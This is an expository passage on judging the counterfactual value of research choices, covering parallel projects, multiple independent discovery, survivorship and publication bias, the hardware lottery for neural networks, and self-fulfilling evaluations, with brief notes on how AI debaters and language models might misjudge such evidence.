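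This was a very good way to get a bomb quickly but a poor way to find out which route was best. The final output came from three plants working in sequence, so nobody observed what each method would have achieved alone. The bomb designs were not independent either. When plutonium proved unworkable in the planned "gun" design, Oppenheimer shifted the laboratory's effort to a different design in two weeks. The managers were right to do this because they wanted a weapon, but a funder who moves people and ideas between routes can no longer compare the routes cleanly.

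Thermal diffusion is also a rare case in which a project learned that it had rejected something useful. It found out only because Philip Abelson had been developing the method independently for the Navy.

Parallel work suited the Manhattan Project better than it suits comparing agendas. The project's routes all led to the same product, and any one would have been enough, whereas X and Y may have quite different goals. A laboratory that gives each agenda half its people learns only how each does at that size. Nelson also expected managers to cut the list of competing projects as their estimates improved, so most projects would never reach a final outcome.

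### Comparing similar laboratories

Another laboratory may have chosen Y. Chen, Li and Mao (2023) apply this idea to selective labels in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. A person whom one decision-maker rejects might have been accepted by another, so a lenient judge's cases can provide some evidence about the defendants that a strict judge keeps in jail.

This works best when the decision-makers see similar cases. But laboratories choose agendas that suit their own people and equipment, so a laboratory that took up Y was probably better placed to do it than one that turned it down. Its success therefore doesn't show what the other laboratory would have achieved. If every laboratory rejected Y, there is no result to observe.

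Holland calls the assumption behind such comparisons unit homogeneity: two units would respond in the same way to the same treatment. Scientists make it plausible by preparing samples that look identical, but nobody can do this with laboratories. Stafford and colleagues note that researchers can get closer by comparing applicants just above and just below a funding line, but this requires many applicants near the line.

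### When a whole field chooses

These remedies work worst for the biggest decisions, such as whether a country's fusion researchers should concentrate on magnets or lasers. Only a few countries face this choice, and randomising among five of them would produce two small groups that differ in wealth, talent and much else.

The laboratories being compared also affect one another. Suppose there are ten equally good laboratories and five of them choose X, which raises the output of each by 10 units. The other five read the published findings and gain 6 units each. The X laboratories are then ahead by only 4 units each, although X raised the field's total output by 80.

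The comparison can also overstate the value of X. If the X laboratories gain 5 units each by hiring the best people away from the others, which lose 5 units each, then X appears to be worth 10 units per laboratory, even though the field as a whole has gained nothing.

When the field pursues both agendas, researchers still can't observe what either would have produced alone, because the two camps read each other's papers and compete for the same students and money.

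### What limits remain

Even when nobody can estimate the value of the agenda that wasn't chosen, the difference in value between the two agendas can be bounded. Suppose X is the chosen agenda, Y is the alternative, and V is 1 for an agenda that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. If X succeeded, V(X) − V(Y) is either 1 or 0, so choosing X was at least as good as choosing Y. If X failed, the difference is 0 or −1, so choosing Y would have been at least as good.

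Suppose a laboratory has made 100 such choices, rejecting one agenda each time, and ten of its picks succeeded. Anywhere from none to all of the rejected agendas might have succeeded, so the average impact of its choices is between +10 and −90 percentage points. This range stays 100 points wide even if the laboratory makes more choices, because each one adds another rejected agenda whose outcome is unknown.

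To narrow the range, the laboratory needs an assumption or some results from the agendas it rejected. If it assumes that at most 20% of them would have succeeded, the range shrinks to between +10 and −10 points. If instead other groups pursue 30 of the rejected agendas and three succeed, and these results are a fair guide to what the laboratory would have achieved, then between 3% and 73% of all the rejected agendas would have succeeded. The average impact is then between +7 and −63 points.

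The laboratory would learn much more by picking the 30 rejected agendas at random and funding them itself. If three succeeded, it would estimate that 10% of all its rejected agendas would have succeeded, the same rate as for the agendas it chose. That would suggest that its judgment had added nothing, although with a sample this small the true rate for the rejected agendas could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

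A field that makes one large choice cannot draw such a sample. Researchers can see whether the chosen agenda succeeded, but any more precise assessment of the choice depends on someone's judgment of how the alternative would have gone.

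## What multiple independent discovery says about counterfactual impact

When two groups independently make the same discovery, each group's work gives some idea of what would have happened without the other. In 2013, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University each worked out how the same two proteins fit together, apparently without knowing how far the other had got. Irvine's structure became public on 19 June and Leiden's on 21 August. The Leiden team wrote that the proteins sat in "essentially identical" positions in both structures.

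*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Irvine and Leiden papers as an example of a scientific race. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and gathered 52 citations in five years, against 39 for Leiden's in a less prominent journal. But if the Irvine team had worked on something else, biologists would probably have had the structure only nine weeks later, so Irvine's counterfactual impact, at least on when the structure became available, was just those nine weeks.

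Suppose a discovery is worth 10 units a year, and another group would have made it three years later. Over fifty years the discovery yields 500 units, but the laboratory's decision to pursue it added only 30, the value of having the discovery three years earlier. If nobody else would ever have made it, the decision added all 500.

The sociologist Robert Merton called a discovery made independently by two or more people or groups a "multiple", and one made by a single person or group a "singleton". If most discoveries are multiples, or would be if researchers kept working on them, then most research-direction decisions mainly affect when a discovery happens. Rejecting agenda Y would also do less harm than it seems to, because someone else would make the same discoveries.

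### Lists of multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 "multiples", discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Famous multiples include calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, points out that scholars had been rediscovering the idea of multiples for centuries. His own collection had more than 260 cases, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Multiple Discovery in Science*.

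Merton went much further than the lists. In 1961 he proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. On this view, a singleton usually has only one discoverer because rivals stop once they read the published result. One of Merton's arguments, according to the historian John Hedley Brooke, was that scientists worry so much about priority because they expect somebody else to get there first. Merton also pointed to Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished, which others later made again.

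The lists can't show how common multiples are, because they leave out discoveries made only once. Merton's 260 cases could come from 300 discoveries or from three million. The economist Matt Clancy makes this objection in *How common is independent discovery?* and concludes that the lists prove only that multiples are possible. People who compile the lists also look mostly at famous discoveries, where historians have searched hardest for rival claims.

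### A model of how many people make each discovery

One way to estimate a rate from multiples is to assume a distribution for how often they occur. If many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a particular discovery, the number who succeed roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average number of discoverers, μ. The probability that exactly k people make the discovery is μ^k e^(−μ) / k!. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who is closely associated with this approach, analysed a version by Brannigan and Wanner in *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance* (1986).

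If μ is 1, then 1,000 possible discoveries turn out, on average, as follows:

| Independent discoverers per discovery | Number of discoveries | Total discoverers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 0 |
| 1 | 368 | 368 |
| 2 | 184 | 368 |
| 3 | 61 | 184 |
| 4 or more | 19 | 80 |

Researchers make 632 of the 1,000 discoveries. Of these, 264 (42%) are multiples. But 632 of the 1,000 discoverers (63%) share their discovery with someone else. The percentages differ because a multiple counts once among discoveries and at least twice among discoverers. In the same way, most students at a university can be in large classes even if most classes are small.

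A historian who picks a discovery from a textbook and asks whether it would still have been made without one of its discoverers should use a probability of 42%. A laboratory that has made a discovery and asks whether anyone else would have made it should use 63%. The second figure is higher because a discoverer is more likely to be working on a crowded problem than an uncrowded one.

Even so, the model is a poor argument that discoveries are inevitable. When μ is 1, nobody makes 368 of the 1,000 possible discoveries. For researchers to make 95% of them, μ would have to be about 3, and 84% of the discoveries made would then be multiples.

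The model also lets us estimate μ from a list that omits every singleton, because the ratio of triplets to twins in a Poisson distribution is μ/3. A list with 30 triplets for every 100 twins would imply that μ is 0.9. This works only if historians are equally likely to notice triplets and twins. They are probably more likely to notice a triplet, because three rival claims are harder to overlook than two.

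### Forestalled rivals and crowded problems

In the model, researchers keep working on a problem regardless of what others find. In practice, publication stops or redirects rivals, so fewer twins are recorded than if those rivals had continued the same work.

Hill and Stein could observe some of this redirection. They compared teams that lost a race after completing their protein structure with teams that lost after collecting their data but before completing the structure. The second group took 1.4 years longer to get from data collection to publication, and tended to add more structures and write more about what the protein does. A historian who read only their papers might not realize that these teams had nearly made the same discovery as the winners.

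Clancy reviews a study by Lück and colleagues of what happened when the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patent. Applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5% to 15%, so earlier disclosure prevented some duplication, but most of the overlap continued.

If publication were the main reason multiples are rare, cutting communication between scientists should produce many more of them. Wars have cut such communication. After the First World War began, the share of citations to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that the topics grew steadily further apart until the war ended.

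The Cold War separated American and Soviet mathematicians for much longer. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years, until he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. This suggests that scientists who lose contact end up working on different questions more often than they duplicate each other's answers.

Neither case is a clean test, because war also changes what governments pay scientists to study. Clancy notes that American mathematicians' output and citations changed little overall after Soviet work became available. Perhaps the most important Soviet results had already reached the West, or Western mathematicians had found them independently.

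Another problem with the model is that μ differs between discoveries. Suppose half of all possible discoveries have a μ of 1.9 and the other half have a μ of 0.1. The average is still 1, but 60% of discoveries are multiples and 81% of discoverers have a twin. A discoverer has an 85% chance of having a twin if μ is 1.9, and about a 10% chance if μ is 0.1. The overall figures are not much use to a particular laboratory, which has to know which half its problem is in.

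### How often scientists duplicate each other

To measure the rate of multiple independent discovery, researchers need a record of all the projects in a field, including those beaten to publication. Hill and Stein found one in structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require each team to deposit its structure in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. If a second team deposits its structure before the first team's becomes public, the second team almost certainly did the work independently.

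Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races from 1999 to 2017. About 5% of projects were in a race, and 2.9% lost one. They also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance of losing a race at 27% on average.

The survey asked about a very promising project, so it is fairer to compare the answers with similar projects in the archive. Of those, 8.1% lost a race, which narrows the gap but still means the biologists overestimated the risk about threefold. Only 9% of the people Hill and Stein contacted responded, and those who worry about rivals may have been more likely to answer.

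The 2.9% also understates total duplication because it excludes near-ties and teams that lost before depositing anything. Among races with the necessary dates, Hill and Stein counted 1,778 losses before deposit and 979 after. The corrected rate could therefore be two or three times as high, and it would still leave out teams that gave up before collecting any data.

Clancy reviews estimates from other fields, including a survey by Hagstrom and studies by Painter and colleagues, Bikard, and Ganguli and colleagues:

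| Evidence of duplication | Rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Academics who said in 1966 that a rival had already anticipated their current project | About 2.5% per project | Assumes that respondents were, on average, halfway through |
| New technical terms that several papers on evolutionary medicine introduced in the same year | 5.6% of terms | May count two papers by one author |
| Pairs of biomedical papers that other papers habitually cite together | About 0.03% of papers | Misses papers with few citations or no accessible text |
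| US patent office decisions on who invented something first, 1998 to 2014 | 0.02% of patents | Counts only disputes that reached a decision |
| Later patent applications that failed because they were not new | At most 8% of patents in ten years | May include copying, and omits inventors who searched first and gave up |

Clancy considers 2% to 3% plausible for academic papers. In Hagstrom's survey, 63% of scientists said that a rival had beaten them at least once in their career, which sounds much higher but is consistent with this. A scientist who runs forty projects, each with a 2.5% risk, has a 64% chance of losing at least one. (The 63% in the Poisson example is a different quantity, because it refers to a single discovery.)

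These rates measure simultaneous discovery, but a laboratory choosing an agenda wants to know whether anyone would eventually make the discovery without it. Clancy estimates this roughly by assuming that if a scientist drops a project, the chance of someone else publishing the result stays at 2% to 3% a year. The chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is then 54% to 67%. At 2.5% a year, the expected number of other discoverers reaches 1, the value of μ in the Poisson example, after 40 years.

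### How much time a choice gains

These annual rates make it possible to estimate the value of a choice. Let b be the yearly benefit of a discovery, r the yearly rate at which someone else would make it, and d the annual discount rate. In year t, the laboratory's choice adds b only if nobody else would have made the discovery by then, which has probability e^(−rt). Discounting multiplies this by e^(−dt). Adding up all future years gives an expected gain of b / (r + d).

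With d at 3% and r at 2.5%, the gain is about 18 years' worth of benefits. The discovery itself is worth b/d, or about 33 years' worth, so the laboratory's choice accounts for 55% of that value. If r is 10%, the gain falls to about 8 years' worth, or 23% of the value. The choice matters in both cases, but much more when few others are trying.

The formula assumes that r stays constant, but r may rise or fall over time. A missed discovery may become easier to see as the field fills in the surrounding knowledge. But researchers may move on, so that nobody looks for it again.

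Rivals can also change each other's speed. Pavlus (2025), in *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*, reports Hill and Stein's finding that teams working on the most contested proteins deposited their results two months faster but did lower-quality work. If one team had not competed, the other might have taken longer and done better work. The gap between their publication dates may therefore understate how much time the winner gained and overstate the value of that time.

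### Big ideas and obscure ones

Clancy concludes that scientists are much more likely to duplicate ideas they can see will be important. In other work he reviews, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would get, using only facts available before anyone started on it. Proteins with high predicted citations attracted many more teams. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

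Patents follow a similar pattern, since valuable ones are more likely to be the reason an examiner rejects a later application. Clancy suggests that if the chance of someone else making an important discovery were 10% a year, the chance that nobody else would make it within 20 years would be 12%. The 10% is illustrative, and no study he reviews estimates it directly.

The discoveries most at risk would then be those that look unimportant in advance and turn out to matter. Even a neglected idea can have a second discoverer, though. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis took off only in 2002, but the statistician Harold Hotelling independently developed the same method in the 1930s.

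A laboratory may have to trade the value of an agenda against the chance that others will make the same discoveries. Suppose agenda X would bring 100 units a year, with a 10% chance each year that others make its discoveries. Agenda Y would bring only 50 units a year, but with a 2.5% chance. With the same 3% discount rate, choosing X gains about 770 units and choosing Y about 910. Y is the better choice despite being less valuable, as long as the laboratory is right about its value. That is hard to know, because the lack of other people working on Y may be a sign that it isn't worth much.

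If laboratories all reason this way, they could leave an important problem unstudied. Merton warned that we usually know who made a discovery but not how many people tried, so we don't know how many it takes to make success likely. If funders avoid duplication by backing only one or two groups, he wrote, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable".

For example, ten laboratories might each have an independent 10% chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, and if one laboratory leaves, it falls only to 61%. Each laboratory on its own is therefore nearly redundant, but if eight of them leave for that reason, the chance falls to 19%.

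### Whether science was bound to arrive where it did

Philosophers argue about a broader version of this question. Ian Hacking asked whether any successful investigation of the same subject would have reached equivalent results. Inevitabilists say yes, and contingentists say no. Andrew Pickering, a contingentist, argued that physicists could have built an equally successful physics without quarks.

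Inevitabilists tend to reply that contingentists should produce this alternative physics. Léna Soler argued in a 2015 collection on the dispute that contingentists need not accept the demand. It does seem unfair, because building a rival physics might take thousands of people decades and, as with any rejected research agenda, nobody has funded the work.

Multiple independent discoveries seem to favour the inevitabilists. Brooke notes that they fit a simple picture of science in which an innovation becomes irresistible once enough data has built up. Contingentists reply that most independent discoverers read the same journals and learned the same methods, so their agreement may reflect a shared education as well as the facts.

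Cases from separate cultures are therefore stronger evidence. Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found the Bernoulli numbers, and historians have argued that they did so independently. This is good evidence that some results don't depend on one tradition. Mathematics may be unusual, though, since people who start from whole numbers study the same object wherever they live.

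The dispute between inevitabilists and contingentists matters less to a funder than it might seem. Inevitabilists can accept that one group giving up might delay a discovery by forty years, a long time for patients waiting for a treatment. Contingentists can accept that two laboratories with the same equipment will often find the same thing within months.

### Near-twins, shared training and whole agendas

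Many multiples are less alike than the lists suggest. Darwin and Wallace both proposed evolution by natural selection, and colleagues presented the idea on behalf of both men in July 1858, but it attracted little interest. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* came out the next year with a large body of evidence and had a much greater effect. Wallace's work is good evidence that someone else would have proposed natural selection without Darwin, but much weaker evidence that someone else would have persuaded biologists as quickly.

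Merton argued that a duplicate discovery makes other scientists more likely to notice a finding and helps confirm it. If Leiden's structure confirmed Irvine's, Leiden's work had some counterfactual impact even though it came second.

Another difficulty is that independent discoveries can share causes, since "independent" usually means only that neither discoverer copied the other. Irvine and Leiden both worked in a field that already had X-ray facilities, trained crystallographers and a public archive. If governments had never paid for these, neither team would have found the structure. The race provides evidence about what would have happened if one team had chosen differently, but almost none about what would have happened if the whole field had.

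Drawing conclusions about an agenda is even harder, because it may involve dozens of findings, along with new tools and trained people. If an agenda needs ten findings, and others would independently make each one within ten years with probability 80%, the chance that they make all ten is only 11%. But this calculation may understate their chance of reaching the agenda's goal, because one finding often makes the next easier, and they might reach the goal through different findings.

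A research agenda can depend heavily on particular people. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov built a school at Moscow State University that lasted for decades and attracted students such as Vladimir Arnold. Clancy cites Borjas and Doran, who found that American mathematicians did far less work in the school's main subfields than the size of American mathematics would suggest. Others might have proved any one of the school's theorems, but for decades nobody in the United States built an equivalent school.

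### What a debater can claim from a multiple

Suppose two AI debaters are debating agendas X and Y, and the one arguing for Y claims that other groups will pursue X anyway. The Darwin and Wallace case would give the judge very little reason to believe this, because it shows only that duplication sometimes happens. Evidence about X would help much more. If two other groups are working on X, and each has a 10% chance a year of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19% a year. The laboratory would lose about five years, on average, by leaving X to them.

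A judge can check parts of this argument, such as whether the two groups exist, how much money they have and what they have published, but the 10% is still a guess. The debater arguing for X could reply that the other groups depend on the laboratory's results, are pursuing a different version of X, or would leave the field if the laboratory did.

If the debaters are arguing about a past choice, a documented multiple discovery supports a stronger claim. A debater can say that the finding didn't depend on either discoverer alone, and can use the gap between the two dates as a rough estimate of how much sooner the first discoverer's work produced it. The debater can't make these claims about everything the first discoverer's agenda produced.

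A debater also cannot treat a singleton as proof that its discoverer was irreplaceable, because publication may have stopped others who were close to the same result. To make that case, the debater would need evidence that nobody else was working on the problem, such as grant records, conference programmes or the notebooks of likely rivals.

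## Abandoned directions that left no record

Researchers who give up on an idea seldom write about it, so a debater who looks for the notebooks of unsuccessful rivals will often find nothing. An agenda that a laboratory rejects never produces a result, and few outsiders see the full or partial results of one that it tries and then abandons. People who learn about research from the surviving records are prone to survivorship bias, the error of studying only cases that lasted long enough to be recorded.

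### Wald's missing aircraft

The standard illustration comes from the Second World War, when the American military wanted to add armour to its planes and tended to favour the parts where returning planes had the most hits. Abraham Wald, a mathematician working for a statistics group at Columbia University, assumed that enemy fire hit all parts of a plane about evenly. He concluded that the parts with few holes on returning planes were the vulnerable ones, because planes hit there tended not to return.

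In popular versions of the story, Wald tells the air force to armour the engines. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for this scene, and Wald's surviving memoranda contain no advice about armour. But the reasoning is authentic, because Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis later described it in print.

Most of the memoranda deal with the harder problem of estimating how likely a plane is to survive a hit when nobody can inspect the planes that went down. In one example, 400 planes fly out and 380 return. Of these, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, four have three, two have four and two have five. Wald assumed that enemy fire brought down all 20 missing planes, so 80 planes were hit and 60 of them came back.

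Let q be the chance of surviving a hit, and suppose it is the same for every hit. A plane that returns with one hit then stands for 1/q planes that would have returned with one hit if the bullets had been harmless. A plane with two hits stands for 1/q², and so on. These must add up to the 80 planes that took hits:

32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80.

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down. Wald could work this out because he knew that 400 planes had taken off, but historians of research seldom know how many directions were started.

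### A hit rate from the surviving record

Suppose laboratories start 100 research directions. Ten succeed, and people write about all ten. The laboratories drop the other 90, and only 20 of those leave a written record. A historian who reads every record will find 30 directions and ten successes, a success rate of 33%. The true rate is 10%, but the historian can't learn this from the records, because the other 70 directions left none.

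More generally, if the true hit rate is p and a fraction r of the failures leave a record, the historian will see a hit rate of p / (p + r(1 − p)). Because r varies from field to field, the bias can also distort comparisons between fields. Suppose that clinical and theoretical research both succeed 10% of the time, but that 80% of clinical failures leave a record and only 10% of theoretical ones do. Clinical research will appear to succeed 12% of the time and theoretical research 53%. A funder who trusted these figures would move money into theory even though the two fields succeed equally often.

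### Lessons drawn from winners

Survivorship bias also distorts advice about how to succeed. Jerker Denrell argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that risky practices can look good among surviving organisations even if they make no difference on average.

Suppose 100 bold laboratories each put everyone on one agenda, and 100 cautious laboratories each spread their people over several. Half the bold laboratories produce results worth 100 units and half produce nothing, while every cautious laboratory produces 50, so the two strategies are equally good on average. The laboratories that produced nothing then close. To a visitor who sees only the remaining laboratories, the bold strategy looks twice as good. It would look the same if only 30 of the 100 bold laboratories had succeeded, although it would then have averaged 30 units and been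 the worse choice.

Krakovsky (2004) reports that Denrell had this idea at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and ability to win support from sceptics. Denrell thought people would also need these qualities "in order to fail spectacularly."

In the example of 100 directions, suppose all ten successes came from teams that kept going through five bad years, but so did 60 of the failures. Then only ten of the 70 teams that persisted succeeded, or 14%, which is the figure a manager needs when deciding whether to continue. The written record will probably exaggerate this rate, because long projects tend to leave more documents behind. If 15 of the 20 recorded failures were persistent teams, the success rate for persistent teams would appear to be ten out of 25, or 40%.

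Readers can make the same mistake with Project Hindsight and TRACES, which traced successful technology back to its origins. TRACES found that undirected research was common in the history of its five innovations, but neither study shows how often such research leads to useful technology, because neither counted the research that produced none.

### How much goes unwritten

To measure what is missing, researchers need a list of projects that someone drew up before the results were known. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), used the archive of TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists. Reviewers vet each proposal, and the programme requires samples large enough to detect an effect, so poor design is an unlikely explanation for most null results, those that fail to support the researchers' hypotheses. Franco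 and colleagues searched for papers from each experiment and emailed the researchers when they found none. They could classify 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012:

| Result | Experiments | Never written up | Written up but unpublished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 | 31 | 56 |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 | 32 | 40 |
| Null | 48 | 31 | 7 | 10 |

Researchers published 62% of the strong results and 21% of the null ones. Most of this gap arose before they submitted a paper to a journal. Once they had written up an experiment, its chance of publication was about the same whether the result was strong or null.

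Journals may still have influenced what researchers chose to write up. Of 26 researchers who explained by email why they had not written up a null result, 15 said that such results had no chance of publication. Nine had given the work a lower priority and turned to other projects. Two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses with smaller and less representative samples, and readers of those papers cannot tell that a better experiment had produced a null result.

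Drug projects are closer in scale to research directions than survey experiments are, because a company may spend years on one before deciding whether to continue. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) followed 640 drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008. Of these, 344 failed, and journals published trial results for only 138 of the failures (40%).

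Companies dropped 74 of the drugs for commercial reasons, such as bankruptcy, and results were published for only six of them (8%), compared with 49% of the other failures. Some of those 74 drugs might have worked, so the literature has the least information on the abandoned projects that may most deserve another look. London and Kimmelman point out in *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure* that even drugs that don't work can provide evidence about theories of disease if their trials are well designed.

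Earlier trials also go unreported. Lucassen, Schutte and colleagues (2026), in *The insufficient publication of early-phase clinical trials in oncology*, found no full results for 11% of 64 trials of cancer drugs that European regulators later approved, and none for 39% of 57 trials of abandoned cancer drugs. They warn against comparing the two groups directly, because the samples differ in other ways. The 39% may also be too low, since they found these trials through public registries and companies don't have to register all early trials.

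The Pharmaceutical Journal describes a 2015 study in the *BMJ* that found full publication for 75% of trials of licensed drugs and 37% of trials of drugs whose development had stalled. If successes and failures left records at these rates, a true hit rate of 10% would appear to be 18%. With the rates for strong and null survey experiments, it would appear to be 25%. Both figures are below the 33% in the invented example, but the publication rates behind them come from projects that had a formal proposal or a registry entry. A direction that a team explores for six months and then drops may have neither.

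### Neural networks and the hardware lottery

Adding the missing failures to the record corrects it only if we can tell which directions failed. This can be hard, as it was with neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. Today's leading AI systems depend on them, but from the 1960s to the mid-1980s most AI researchers worked on symbolic methods, in which programmers give the machine facts and rules. Deep neural networks, which have many layers of units, were not widely accepted until the 2010s.

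Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that neural networks made little progress in those decades largely because of the available computers. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each connection, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. But training a network requires multiplying large grids of numbers, and the processors of the time handled instructions one at a time and fetched data through a narrow channel, which made networks with many layers impractical.

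In the early 1980s, some researchers pointed out that neural networks would need machines that did many calculations at once. Engineers then built several specialised machines, but some suited symbolic methods better, and others were too expensive to improve without a consumer market. In the 2000s, researchers found that graphics chips, designed for video games and animation, were very good at the multiplications that neural networks require. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

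Hooker says that an idea has won the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She says symbolic methods won an earlier lottery because the main AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, worked well for logic and rules.

Hardware probably isn't the whole explanation. Hooker says that breakthroughs usually need several things to go right at once. The 2012 leap in image recognition also relied on ImageNet, an enormous collection of labelled photographs that did not exist in the 1990s. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. This is true of any direction that nobody pursued.

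A reviewer of the field might well have counted neural networks among the 90 failures in 1995, but would have counted them among the ten successes in 2015. A laboratory that dropped them in 1990 may still have made a good decision, given the computers it could buy.

### Directions that never came back

Anyone arguing for an unpopular agenda can cite neural networks to show that experts sometimes abandon good ideas. But we can't infer how often neglected directions succeed from one that did, or how often persistence works from looking only at successful people who persisted.

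The opposite mistake is to assume that good ideas always come back. Neural networks returned because the early papers survived, some researchers kept working on them, and sales to video game players funded the chips they needed. Suppose an equally good idea has a one-in-three chance of getting each of these, independently. It then has a 1 in 27 chance of returning, so by Wald's method each idea that returns represents, on average, 27 equally good ones, of which 26 are lost. But nobody has counted the abandoned directions, so we can't estimate that chance from data as Wald did with his 400 planes, and the true number could as easily be 2 or 2,000 as 27.

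Charles Babbage's general-purpose computer shows how completely an abandoned direction can be lost. He designed it in 1837 but never built it, partly because he had trouble making sufficiently precise parts. Nobody continued the work after he died in 1871, and others rediscovered his main ideas about a century later. We know this was a rediscovery because his plans survived.

Some directions that fail now may also succeed once suitable hardware exists. Hooker discusses capsule networks, an unusual computer vision design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for standard neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about Transformers, the design behind most current language models. Because new chips suit Transformers so well, researchers may neglect other designs, such as text diffusion, that could prove better in the long run.

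Other directions leave no trace because nobody thought of them. The philosopher Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. He argued, partly from nineteenth-century theories of heredity, that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted. Today's scientists are therefore probably missing some too. Stanford could identify a missed theory only if somebody eventually thought of it, so his cases also exclude any that nobody has thought of. Science now employs far more people, who might miss fewer alternatives, but nobody can count the ones they still miss.

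### Teaching a model from past decisions

A language model learns about past research decisions mainly from papers, histories and memoirs. In the invented example, it would learn about only the 30 recorded directions and estimate the hit rate at 33%. More text of the same kind would only make it more confident in that wrong estimate. A reward model trained on citations would have a similar gap, because unpublished work has no citations.

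A debate may not correct the error either. If the debater for agenda X lists six famous teams that persisted and won, the debater for agenda Y will want to name teams that persisted just as long and failed, but many of those left nothing to cite. The debater for Y can still explain survivorship bias, but the judge may find a general warning less persuasive than six famous examples.

Developers could try to correct the data by giving more weight to recorded failures. In the example, counting each recorded failure 4.5 times turns 20 failures into 90 and restores the true hit rate of 10%. But to choose that weight, they would need to know how many directions the laboratories had started.

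Reweighting also works only if the recorded failures resemble the unrecorded ones, and in the drug data they don't. Commercial reasons account for 22% of all failed drugs but only 4% of failed drugs with published results. A model trained on the reweighted data could learn the right hit rate but would still greatly underestimate how often companies abandon drugs for business reasons.

A laboratory could avoid both problems for its own work by listing every direction at the start and recording the reason when each one stops. But one laboratory starts few directions, so its list would take many years to grow long enough to teach a model much.

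## When endorsement itself produces success

A complete list of directions would include the missing failures, but it could still mislead. The laboratory gives more people, money and patience to the directions it believes in, and some succeed because of this support. A self-fulfilling evaluation is a favourable assessment that helps cause the success it predicted.

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates the general idea with an invented bank. In 1932 the bank is solvent, but depositors hear a rumour that it isn't. They queue to withdraw their savings, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton wrote that in such cases "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right.

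Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy covers only beliefs that start out false. In his example, an auditor could have shown that the bank was solvent before the rumour spread, but nobody can check a research agenda's merit on the day a laboratory chooses it. Praise for an agenda may therefore have been right, wrong or right by accident, and the agenda's later success doesn't show which.

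### A judge who flips a coin

In the earlier example of strong and weak teams, an agenda's chance of success was its merit, m (the chance that its idea was right), times e, the chance that its team could make the idea work. Suppose that e depends on resources, so that the judge's verdict determines e but has no effect on m. The agenda that the judge backs has an e of 80%. The other continues on a small budget, perhaps at another university, with an e of 20%.

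Now suppose that two agendas both have a merit of 50% and the judge picks one by flipping a coin. The backed agenda succeeds 40% of the time and the other 10% of the time. If their results are independent, exactly one succeeds in about 42 of every 100 such decisions. The judge picked the successful agenda in about 36 of those 42, and so appears to be right 86% of the time.

The observer in this example is misled even after seeing how both agendas turned out. A laboratory choosing between X and Y rarely sees both outcomes.

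A judge can even pick the worse agenda every time and look competent. Suppose X has a merit of 25% and Y has a merit of 50%:

| | X succeeds | Y succeeds | Successes per 100 decisions | Judge appears right when exactly one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge always backs X | 20% | 10% | 30 | 69% |
| Judge always backs Y | 5% | 40% | 45 | 93% |

Backing makes a correct idea four times as likely to work, so the idea the judge backs will do better than its rival if it has more than a quarter of the rival's merit.

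The results do contain some information, because the better judge has more successes. But comparing the judges' successes is fair only if their endorsements bring the same resources. If the better judge is little known and her backing raises e only to 40%, her picks and the agendas she rejects together produce 25 successes per 100 decisions, fewer than the worse judge's 30.

Even a judge with no influence will have the same flattering record if their opinions happen to match those of funders.

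### Giving out success at random

Merton later coined the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of recognition to go to scientists who already have it. The effect is hard to measure because successful people may simply be better. Healy (2014), in *success breeds success up to a point*, lists luck, bandwagons and slowly revealed quality as possible explanations for runaway success. Experimenters can separate these explanations by randomly choosing who succeeds early.

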